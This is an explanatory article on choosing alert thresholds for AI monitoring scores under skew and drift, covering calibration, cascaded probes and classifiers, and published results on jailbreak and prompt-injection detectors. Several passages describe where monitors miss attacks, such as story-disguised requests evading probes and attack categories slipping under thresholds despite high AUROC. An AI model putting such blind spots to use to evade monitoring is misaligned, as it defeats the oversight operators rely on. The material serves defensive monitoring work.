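# Setting alert thresholds on skewed AI monitoring scores when the data drift

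## What monitoring scores look like and what a threshold decides

Companies that offer AI models as a service often run a separate system, called a monitor, to watch for misuse and misbehaviour. The monitor reads each exchange, meaning one user message and the model's reply, and gives it a score that is higher the more suspicious the exchange looks. The operator picks a threshold, and an exchange that scores above it raises an alert, which may send the exchange to a human reviewer, block the reply or start a check that uses more computing power. An exchange that scores lower passes, and usually nobody looks at it.

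The threshold is hard to choose because nearly all scores fall near the bottom of the scale, while the exchanges that matter are among the few with the highest scores, in the tail of the distribution. The whole distribution also shifts as users, models and attackers change.

The arithmetic here uses an invented chat service that handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its base rate (the share of all exchanges that are harmful) is therefore 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The other 999,900 exchanges are benign, meaning only that they are not what the monitor looks for; they can still be rude or strange. A real operator would not know how many exchanges are harmful.

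### Where the scores come from

One common source of monitoring scores is a classifier, a separate model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from benign. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a classifier called ResponseGuard, which takes a request and a reply and returns a probability of harm in about 68 milliseconds. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a ready-made classifier for developers that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as harassment and violence.

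A probe can monitor a language model without a second model. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers computed at every layer as the model processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests to Google's models for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

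The last source is a prompted language model. The operator gives it the exchange and some instructions, and it returns a verdict or a rating, say from 0 to 100. An operator who can see the model's output probabilities may instead use the probability of the word "Unsafe" as the score. Some operators use these sources in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer.

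### Why the scores pile up

Most of the skew arises simply because harmful exchanges are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a day of a million exchanges includes 999,900 benign ones, and a chart of the day's scores looks like a chart of benign scores alone. Most of the highest scores also belong to benign exchanges, because many of the 999,900 look harmful. Kramár and colleagues tested for such false alarms with harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a well-known 2017 data breach worked. The probe they selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of these look-alikes.

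The second cause is the sigmoid function that most classifiers and probes apply as the last step of the computation. They first produce a raw number z, which can take any value, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Evenly spaced raw values of −4, −7 and −10 become 0.018, 0.0009 and 0.00005, and the last two look like the same point on a chart of scores. The same happens at the top of the scale, where 7 and 10 both become scores above 0.999. Training adds to the effect, because the usual training objective keeps improving as the scores of benign examples get closer to 0.

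Monitors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can produce even more extreme scores. Na examined one whose scores were zero or one 99.8% of the time. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, traced how this happens by cutting the reasoning short after each word and measuring the verdict probability at that point. In one example, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a safe message rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. Across the false alarms they studied, the probability of the wrong verdict also rose on average as the reasoning went on.

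Ratings stated by language models also pile up, but they do so because the models reuse a few round numbers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 15,406 answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and 99.6% of the ratings were multiples of five. By the paper's measure of effective resolution, the ratings were about as fine-grained as a scale with 7 to 12 equally used levels. The numerical range also affects the ratings. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range and kept the answers, criteria and rating model fixed. After conversion to a common 0–100 scale, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale.

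Both experiments concerned the quality of answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to ratings of suspicion, but the tendency of ratings to cluster on a few values probably does. A threshold on a stated rating therefore applies only to one particular prompt and scale. Moving the threshold also changes the number of alerts in jumps, because either all the items tied at 90 raise alerts or none do.

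### What the threshold decides

For a given set of scores, the threshold determines two rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges that raise an alert, and the true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that do. Lowering the threshold can increase both rates but cannot reduce either, and raising it has the opposite effect, so improving one rate risks worsening the other.

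Reviewers experience something else. They see the alert rate, the share of all exchanges that raise an alert, and they learn the precision, the share of alerts that are real. With b for the base rate:

alert rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

precision = (b × TPR) / alert rate

For the invented service, two possible thresholds work out as follows.

| Per day | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
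| FPR | 0.05% | 1% |
| TPR | 80% | 95% |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 10,000 |
| Real alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 20 | 5 |
| Alert rate | 0.058% | 1.01% |
| Precision | 14% | 0.9% |

More than 99% of the alerts at the loose threshold are false, even though its FPR is only 1%, because benign exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. Each day, the loose threshold catches 15 more harmful exchanges than the strict one but raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or about 630 for each additional catch. An automatic second check might handle the extra alerts, but a small team of human reviewers could not.

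Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the monitor. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point about model failures that a 1% failure rate leads to far fewer incidents in a rare category of harm than in a common one. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is therefore almost no guide to precision on a live service. At the loose threshold's rates, precision on such a test set would be 99%.

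The middle of the scale has no special standing either. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, a safety classifier that reasoned before answering had a TPR of 76.9% and an FPR of 15.3% at the default threshold of 0.5. On the invented service, that FPR would mean about 153,000 false alarms a day. Tightening the threshold to hold the FPR at 1% cut the TPR to 13.8%. The same base model, trained for the same task but answering without reasoning, had a TPR of 40.0% at that FPR. The reasoning version was more accurate overall, but too many of its errors were at the very top of the scale, where no threshold could separate them from real cases. At such low FPRs, ratings that a model states in words did worse than token probabilities, and on several datasets they caught nothing.

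Summary measures of ranking can hide poor detection at the threshold an operator uses. The most popular is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It averages over all thresholds, including the great majority that no operator would use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, which most people would call good. At the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to do harm.

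Gao also shows why an FPR means little without its unit. If a monitor checks a harmless task n times, each time with false-alarm probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and ten checks, that is about 40%. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, and without independence the chance can be anywhere from p to n times p. In the invented service, the FPR is measured per exchange. If each conversation had ten exchanges, the strict threshold's FPR of 0.05% could cause false alarms in up to 0.5% of harmless conversations.

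The alert rate is the only one of these quantities that the operator observes directly. Precision can be estimated by reviewing the alerts. Estimating the TPR also requires reviewing exchanges that passed, because the 20 harmful exchanges that the strict threshold misses never enter the alert queue.

### Four kinds of drift

The figures in the table apply to one day. Drift is any later change in the distribution of scores or in what the scores mean, and its effect depends on what has changed.

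Benign traffic can change while the harmful exchanges stay as they were, which alters FPR and precision but not TPR. Kramár and colleagues report that, at the same threshold, one simple probe had an FPR of 1.01% on short coding prompts and 13.55% on very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments). If a tenth of the invented service's benign traffic shifted to long prompts and the FPR on that tenth rose by the same factor of about 13, false alarms would rise from 500 to about 1,120 a day and precision would fall from 14% to under 7%.

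The base rate can change by itself. If a recipe for misusing the service spreads on a forum and harmful exchanges rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, the strict threshold produces 800 real alerts and the same 500 false ones, so precision rises to 62%. If harmful exchanges fall to 10 a day, precision drops below 2%. FPR and TPR stay the same in both cases, provided the new harmful exchanges resemble the old. A team that judges its monitor by precision alone could easily conclude that the monitor had improved or worsened when only the base rate had changed.

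New harmful exchanges often do not resemble the old ones, and then the same score no longer indicates the same probability of harm. An exchange that scores 0.2 may have been almost certainly harmless last month but be a disguised attack today. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite plain attack requests as stories with the request buried inside. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks in plain form and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. Such disguises lower TPR and therefore precision, but the change is very hard to see from the alert queue. If TPR on the invented service fell from 80% to 50%, daily alerts would fall from 580 to 550, a dip that ordinary day-to-day variation could produce. The operator can also change what a score means by revising the policy. Reclassifying some benign exchanges as harmful changes both groups, so it can alter FPR as well as TPR.

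Finally, replacing the scorer or the model it watches can alter all three rates. OpenAI tells users of its moderation endpoint that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer adharbertwork reported that after a switch to a newer moderation model, flags rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000 on a few thousand items, despite custom thresholds. This is one person's account, but the cause seems clear, because the thresholds had been set for the old model's scores and the new model scored on a different scale.

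Another weakness of probes is that they depend on the internals of the model they monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and then altered the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, cut a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning (further training) that takes little compute, did so in 43%. Across all the updates, the probes for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of TPR at an FPR of 1%. Probes for personal information degraded most, so one probe still working after an update is poor evidence that the others are.

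### Exchangeability

To set a threshold from past data, an operator has to assume something about how past and future scores relate. The usual assumption is that the new scores and the calibration set, the past scores used to compute the threshold, are exchangeable. This means that reordering the combined scores does not change their joint distribution. Every ordering is equally likely, so a score's value does not indicate whether it is old or new. Exchangeable scores need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next.

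This assumption lets an operator calculate how likely a new benign score is to exceed all past ones. Suppose the operator has 1,999 past benign scores and one new benign exchange arrives. Barring ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 2,000 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds all the old ones is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds even when the scores are skewed.

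Drift breaks exchangeability. If benign traffic shifts or the scorer is replaced, new benign scores become distinguishable from old ones, and the 1 in 2,000 figure no longer holds. If only the base rate changes, the mixed traffic is no longer exchangeable, but new benign scores are still exchangeable with past ones, so a threshold computed from benign scores keeps its false positive rate. Exchangeability can also fail without drift. If one user sends forty versions of the same question, the forty scores resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration set.

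Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier gives no error signal when it degrades in this way, and that the labels that would expose the problem may take days or weeks to arrive. Gao's experiment had labels, so the false alarm rate could be measured. Thresholds meant to give a 10% rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

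## Choosing the false-alarm rate and the traffic to calibrate on

To compute a threshold, an operator needs a target, such as a number of alerts per day or a false-positive rate, and a set of past scores. A mistake in either leads to too many alerts or too many missed cases.

### Capacity, a fixed FPR and costs

The simplest target is the number of alerts that reviewers can read. Suppose the invented service employs ten reviewers who can each judge 60 alerts a day. The team can handle 600 alerts a day, or 0.06% of exchanges, so the operator sets the threshold at the score that 0.06% of recent exchanges exceed. This requires no labels, because the calculation uses all exchanges, benign and harmful. The result is close to the strict threshold, which raises about 580 alerts a day.

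The average number of alerts per day should be somewhat below capacity, because the daily count varies. If alerts arrive independently, a threshold that averages 580 a day produces more than 600 on about one day in five. A threshold that averages 550 exceeds 600 on about one day in 60. In practice, alerts tend to come in bursts, so a real service needs a larger margin.

A capacity target suits a service where people read every alert, but it doesn't account for how much harm there is. If harmful exchanges rise from 100 to 1,000 a day and the operator keeps adjusting the threshold to hold alerts at 600, the monitor can catch at most 600 of them, even if every alert is real. The operator ends up tightening the threshold when more exchanges need review. It is safer to keep the threshold constant for a period and treat an overflowing queue as a reason to investigate or add reviewers.

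A fixed FPR makes more sense for automatic actions such as blocking a reply, because each false alarm affects a user who did nothing wrong and no reviewer corrects it. The operator can choose the rate by deciding how often an ordinary user should have to tolerate a wrongful block. Someone who has 20 benign exchanges a day will have one wrongly blocked every 100 days on average at an FPR of 0.05%, and every five days at 1%. For an FPR of 0.05%, the threshold is the 99.95th percentile of the benign scores.

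A fixed FPR doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges get through, because the calculation uses only benign scores. Researchers often report results at 1% or 5%, which on the invented service would mean about 10,000 or 50,000 false alarms a day. Rates that high are tolerable only if an alert leads to another automatic check.

Costs provide a target when the operator can say roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a missed harmful exchange and p the probability that a particular exchange is harmful. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting the exchange pass costs p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

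p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm costs $2 in reviewers' time and a miss does $500 of damage, the operator should alert whenever the probability of harm exceeds 2/502, or about 0.4%. At that probability, each catch comes with 250 false alarms, which together cost $500, the same as one miss.

At these costs, the strict threshold totals $11,000 a day ($1,000 for 500 false alarms and $10,000 for 20 misses) and the loose one $22,500. The loose threshold costs more because only 15 of the roughly 9,500 exchanges that score between the two thresholds are harmful. That is 0.16%, well below the 0.4% needed to justify the extra alerts. The precision of all alerts together is a poor guide to this decision because it includes the obvious cases that either threshold would catch. If a miss cost $5,000, the loose threshold would be better, at $45,000 a day against $101,000 for the strict one. The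 two break even when a miss costs about 633 times as much as a false alarm.

In the formula, p is the probability of harm on live traffic, which a monitor's score rarely measures directly. Many classifiers learn from data that is about half harmful. Even if a score s is an accurate probability on such data, the operator has to multiply its odds, s/(1 − s), by 1/9,999 to allow for the invented service's base rate. A score of 0.99 then means a probability of harm of about 1%, and the 0.4% limit corresponds to a score of about 0.976.

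A dollar figure for a rare and very serious harm is hard to defend. Kramár and colleagues weighted error rates instead. For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions. The first two weights make a false-alarm rate ten times as bad as an equal miss rate, but how one false alarm compares with one miss also depends on how many exchanges are benign and how many are harmful. The invented service has 9,999 benign exchanges for every harmful one, so the same weights would make one miss there as bad as about 1,000 false alarms and would favour the loose threshold.

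The team had first given misses a weight of 1. With that weight, one of their probes had an FPR of 0.11% on ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.5% with the final weights. But it missed 17.6% of plain attacks instead of 11.4%, and 69.8% of disguised ones instead of 50.6%. The team judged these miss rates too high and raised the weight. This seems a sensible way to set weights, because most people can look at the resulting error rates and say which they prefer, even though few can say in advance what ratio they believe in.

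The three kinds of target can conflict. If a miss costs $5,000, the loose threshold saves $56,000 a day but produces about 10,000 alerts for a team that can read 600. The usual solution is to put an automatic check between the monitor and the reviewers.

### How staged review loosens the first threshold

In a cascade, a cheap monitor screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage then leads only to one more automatic check. If that check costs one cent and a miss still costs $500, the limit on p falls from 0.4% to 0.002%. This is below the base rate, so even some exchanges that look less suspicious than average are worth checking.

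Suppose the invented service uses its loose threshold for the first stage, which sends on about 10,000 benign exchanges and 95 harmful ones a day. If the second stage clears 95% of the benign ones and keeps 95% of the harmful ones, reviewers receive about 500 false alarms and 90 real ones. Their workload is almost the same as with the strict threshold alone, but they catch 90 harmful exchanges instead of 80. With subscripts for the two stages:

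final FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

final TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

The second-stage rates here apply only to exchanges that the first stage flagged. They are usually worse than rates on ordinary traffic, because different monitors often mistake the same benign exchanges for harmful ones. If the second stage kept 20% of the flagged benign exchanges instead of 5%, reviewers would get 2,000 false alarms. The operator should therefore test the second stage on escalated traffic. Even a very accurate second stage cannot recover the five harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, so a sensible first threshold is as low as the computing budget allows, to keep the TPR high.

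*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes cascades at the AI company Anthropic that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These cascades target jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, the team set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from the company's own attack tests, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. They set the second-stage threshold so that its classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

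The later production version uses a probe as its first stage. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores before the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This works well partly because their errors differ. On attack data, the probe's ranking of exchanges agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

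Anthropic ran this version on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. On the invented service, that would be 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals a day. A probe that blocked replies on its own could not use such a low threshold.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
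|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the company's 2025 system. Most of that improvement cannot come from the cascade, because their rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system more clearly saves computation, needing about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. It is less certain that the system is also safer. Testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, but a count of one is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is above every figure in the table.

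Kramár and colleagues put two thresholds on the probe. An exchange below the lower one passes, an exchange above the upper one raises an alert, and only those in between go to a language model. On their tests, one such cascade had a lower error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of the exchanges. It rose when Flash classified more, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on exchanges with very high or very low probe scores. The error ranges overlapped, though, so the improvement in accuracy may not be real.

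When harm is rare, an upper threshold saves very little computation. If the invented service used the strict threshold as the upper one and the loose threshold as the lower one, only 580 of the 10,095 suspicious exchanges would skip the second check, and 500 of those 580 would be false alarms. An upper threshold is worth having only if nearly all the exchanges above it are harmful.

OpenAI's October 2026 system for monitoring its own AI agents has more stages. After the probes and the model-based reviewer, OpenAI lists an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the company designed the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, even if that means some false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, to find what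 they miss. Each later stage looks at more evidence. The reviewer reads an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, the investigative agent can run code to test what happened, and for sensitive work the automated investigation compares the transcripts with network logs. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, which is fast enough to stop an agent in the middle of a long task but too slow for a system that has to block a chat reply.

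For its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and for internal traffic from its coding tool Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means they would flag too much of this traffic to save any work. The cost formula can lead to the same policy if a miss does enough harm relative to the cost of a model call, since it is then best to have no first-stage threshold.

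### Why curated prompts give the wrong threshold

A threshold meets its target false-alarm rate only on traffic that resembles the calibration set. Curated collections of benign prompts are appealing for calibration because they are public, clean and free of users' private data.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds set on such prompts work on messages from real users. They studied four detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is, each on four open chat models. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign messages from WildChat and 500 from ToxicChat, another collection of real users' messages.

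One of the five detectors, MTK, compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at each layer of the model. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR, its actual FPRs on ToxicChat were 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2% for the four models. Three of the other four detectors also exceeded 5% on every model. HiddenDetect came closer to the target, with FPRs between 2.6% and 9.8%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%.

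With only 200 calibration prompts, some deviation is expected. If the new messages had been exchangeable with the old prompts, though, the FPR would have exceeded about 9% only one time in 20, but it did so in most combinations. The researchers also calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly prompts did. The kind of prompt therefore caused the high FPR, and the number of prompts mattered much less.

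Collecting more curated prompts would not have helped. A larger set gives a more precise estimate of the score that 5% of curated prompts exceed, but the operator needs the score that 5% of live traffic exceeds. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the live scores centred half a standard deviation higher. Then 12.6% of live scores exceed the threshold that 5% of curated scores exceed. With a gap of one standard deviation, 26% do. These two gaps roughly cover the range of MTK's results.

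The same gaps cause proportionally larger errors at stricter targets. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.05% would give 0.26% with the smaller gap and 1.1% with the larger. On the invented service, this means about 2,600 or 11,000 false alarms a day instead of 500. The errors at 5% therefore probably understate the errors at the rates that large services need.

MTK's stored benign examples include other prompts from Dolly, which probably helps explain why Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' messages. A monitor is likely to give unusually low scores to benign data of the kind it learned from, so calibrating on that data sets the threshold too low for other traffic. An operator can avoid this likely cause of the gap by calibrating on a different kind of data.

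Public datasets of real conversations are better but still imperfect. Thresholds from ToxicChat and WildChat transferred between the two datasets more reliably than thresholds from Dolly did, but not exactly. Anthropic's first two systems in the table had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Users met fewer refusals than planned, but the thresholds were higher than the target required, so the classifiers may have missed attacks they could have caught.

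When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real users' messages from ToxicChat, detection fell sharply. On the Llama 2 model with the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attack prompts across the twelve categories they had collected, but only by also flagging almost a quarter of benign messages. With the ToxicChat threshold, the FPR dropped to 5.4% and the average fell to 57.0%.

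### High AUROC with almost no detection

The 57% is an average, and some categories did far worse. In one category, MTK on the Llama 3 model ranked attacks above benign messages about 92% of the time (AUROC 0.918), but at the threshold set for a 5% FPR it caught only 0.2% of the attacks.

These figures are compatible because AUROC compares attacks with all benign messages, while detection at this threshold requires an attack to outscore 95% of them. Suppose every attack in a category scores higher than 92% of benign messages and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold with an FPR of 5% lies above all the attacks and catches none, while one with an FPR of 9% lies below them and catches all. A TPR of zero is possible whenever the AUROC is no higher than 1 − FPR. For the strict threshold's FPR of 0.05%, that limit is 0.9995, so even an AUROC of 0.999 would not guarantee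 that the monitor catches anything.

On Llama 2, the same category came close to this pattern. As the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100%. When scores are this close together, a small error in the threshold can determine whether the monitor catches nearly all of a category or almost none. An operator should measure the TPR separately for each category, both at the target FPR and at nearby rates, such as half and double the target. If a small increase in false alarms would catch a whole category, the operator may want to accept it. If the TPR stays near zero at every acceptable false-alarm rate, changing the threshold won't help and the monitor has to change.

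Changing the monitor can create new gaps in detection. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious examples with prompts resembling the missed category and recalibrated. On Llama 3, the TPR for that category rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On the Mistral model, the TPR for the target category fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

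Detection was much worse at an FPR of 1%. No detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. The one with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4%. Results on a live service could easily be worse, because all the attacks were published and nobody had adapted them to evade these detectors, and because 1% is 20 times the FPR of the invented service's strict threshold.

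Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector for text that tries to override a model's instructions. Detectors based on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, were the strongest overall, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on one difficult test set, and no detector was best everywhere. The results were also sensitive to the threshold. An operator choosing between monitors should therefore compare them on the service's own traffic, at the false-positive rate at which they will run.

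### Building the calibration set

The best source of calibration scores is the service's own recent traffic, scored in shadow mode by the exact version of the monitor that will be deployed. The sample should cover whole weeks, because people use a service differently at weekends. For the invented service, three weeks would provide 21 million scores. If an older monitor is already blocking some exchanges, the operator should score those too. Otherwise the calibration set will lack many of the benign look-alikes that determine where the threshold must be.

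The next step is to remove known harmful cases. Any that remain tend to have high scores, close to or above the threshold, so a few of them can matter. Suppose the operator leaves them all in and picks the score that a share α of the set exceeds. Then α is the alert rate, and rearranging the formula for the alert rate gives

FPR = (α − b × TPR) / (1 − b)

With α at 0.05%, a base rate of 0.01% and a TPR of about 80%, the FPR is 0.042%. The threshold is slightly too high, so the service has about 420 false alarms a day instead of 500 and misses a few more harmful exchanges than necessary. With α at 1%, the effect is negligible.

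The effect becomes serious when the share of harmful exchanges in the calibration set is close to the operator's target alert rate. If a wave of misuse during the calibration period raised harmful exchanges to 1,000 a day, they would make up 0.1% of the set. Only 0.05% of the set can exceed the threshold, so even a perfect monitor would catch at most half of them.

Removing too many exchanges causes the opposite error and sets the threshold too low. Suppose the operator discards the 500 highest-scoring exchanges of each day as suspicious without reading them, and all of them are benign. If the threshold is then set so that 500 of the remaining exchanges exceed it, live traffic will produce 1,000 false alarms a day, twice the target. The operator should remove only exchanges confirmed to be harmful.

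Reviewers don't have to read the whole set to find the harmful exchanges, because those with low scores hardly affect the threshold. They can start at the highest score and read downwards. For one day of the invented service's traffic, they would stop after 500 benign exchanges, having found about 80 harmful ones. The score they have reached is that day's threshold for an FPR of 0.05%.

Duplicates also distort the threshold. If a business customer sends the same harmless template 10,000 times a day and it scores high, those copies alone fill the top of the distribution and raise the threshold for everybody. When the customer leaves, the threshold is far too high. The operator should keep one copy from each group of near-identical exchanges and limit how many exchanges come from a single account. The resulting FPR is for distinct exchanges, so the operator also needs to apply the threshold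 to the full traffic to predict the number of alerts. A template that causes thousands of false alarms is better handled with its own exception.

Finally, the operator should test the threshold on the most recent data. With three weeks of scores, the operator can set the threshold on the first two weeks and test it on the third. A random split would be a weaker test because both parts would cover the same weeks, hiding any change over time. If the strict threshold works as intended, the third week's 7 million exchanges should produce about 3,500 false alarms and 560 true alarms. A total of 6,000 alerts would be far outside ordinary chance variation, and reviewers could read a random sample of them to find out whether benign traffic had changed or misuse had increased.

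The check should also cover different kinds of traffic separately. If 1% of exchanges have very long prompts, an overall FPR of 0.05% can combine an FPR of 1% on those exchanges with 0.04% on the rest. The overall rate would meet the target, but people who work with long documents would be wrongly flagged 25 times as often as everyone else.

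## Putting skewed scores on a usable scale

Many alert rules set the threshold a fixed multiple of the spread above the centre of the calibration set. A few hundred scores are enough to estimate the centre and spread, whereas estimating a 99.95th percentile directly takes thousands. These rules suit normal (bell-shaped) distributions, in which 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. On skewed scores, they can raise many times more alerts.

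### How rules for symmetric data fail

Suppose the natural logarithms of a monitor's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then follow a lognormal distribution, which has a median of 1 and a long right tail. They could be the odds s/(1 − s) computed from a probability score s, but they are not probabilities, because they can exceed 1. Multiplying every score by the same constant would not change the percentages below.

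These scores have a mean of e^(1/2) = 1.65 and a standard deviation of √((e − 1)e) = 2.16, so the threshold is 1.65 + 3 × 2.16 = 8.13. A score exceeds 8.13 when its logarithm exceeds ln 8.13 = 2.10, and 1.8% of a standard normal distribution lies above 2.10. The invented service would therefore have about 18,000 false alarms a day instead of the expected 1,350.

A popular alternative uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. A few extreme values hardly affect either. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. The lognormal scores have a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.599, so the scaled MAD is 0.888 and the threshold is 1 + 3 × 0.888 = 3.66. The logarithm of 3.66 is 1.30, so 9.7% of scores exceed the threshold.

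Boxplots, a standard chart for showing a distribution, mark a value as unusual if it lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. The quartiles here are 0.51 and 1.96, which puts this limit, called the fence, at 4.14. The fence's logarithm is 1.42, and 7.8% of scores lie above the fence, compared with 0.35% for normal data. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008) also note in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions* that the usual fence often wrongly marks many points as outliers when the data are skewed.

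The robust rules do worse than the mean because they set the threshold too close to the bulk of the scores. The MAD and the quartiles measure that narrow bulk and exclude the tail. Excluding the tail helps when it consists of errors, but most of a monitor's tail is ordinary benign traffic.

### Logs and log-odds

Taking logarithms first solves the problem in this example. The logs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold is 3 and 0.135% of scores exceed it. On the original scale the threshold is e³ = 20.1, about two and a half times the 8.13 that the same rule gave on raw scores. For the service's target of 0.05%, the operator would use 3.29 standard deviations, or a raw score of 26.8.

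For scores between 0 and 1, the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), are usually a better choice than the plain log. They undo the sigmoid and recover the raw number that the classifier or probe computed. Near 0, the log and the log-odds are almost identical. Near 1, they differ greatly. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 have logs of −0.01 and −0.0001, but log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2. Thresholds often lie near the top of the scale, where the plain log would squash the scores together.

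Neither transformation guarantees a normal shape. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the standard deviation is also 1, so the mean-plus-three rule sets the threshold at 4 and again flags 1.8% of raw scores (e⁻⁴). After logs, the distribution has a long left tail, and the rule gives a threshold of 26.3 on the original scale, which about four scores in a trillion exceed. Taking logs therefore gives the right alert rate on lognormal scores but almost no alerts on exponential ones, even though the rule flags the same share of raw scores in both cases.

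Zeros also have no logarithm, so a common fix is to add a small constant to every score first. In *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video*, Rousseeuw, Raymaekers and Hubert (2016) took ln(0.1 + d), where d measures how far a point lies from the bulk of the data, and then set a cutoff of 2.58 MADs above the median. Their d was typically around 1, so adding 0.1 did little harm. For probability scores of 0.0001 and 0.001, the same constant would shrink the gap between the logs from 2.3 to 0.009. The constant has to be small compared with the scores the operator wants to tell apart.

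### Fitting a transformation to the data

With a Box-Cox transformation, the operator estimates from the data how strongly to compress the tail. It turns a positive score x into

(x^λ − 1)/λ, or ln x when λ = 0

At λ = 1 the shape stays the same, and smaller values of λ pull in the right tail more. The Yeo-Johnson transformation also accepts zeros and negative numbers:

for x ≥ 0: ((1 + x)^λ − 1)/λ, or ln(1 + x) when λ = 0

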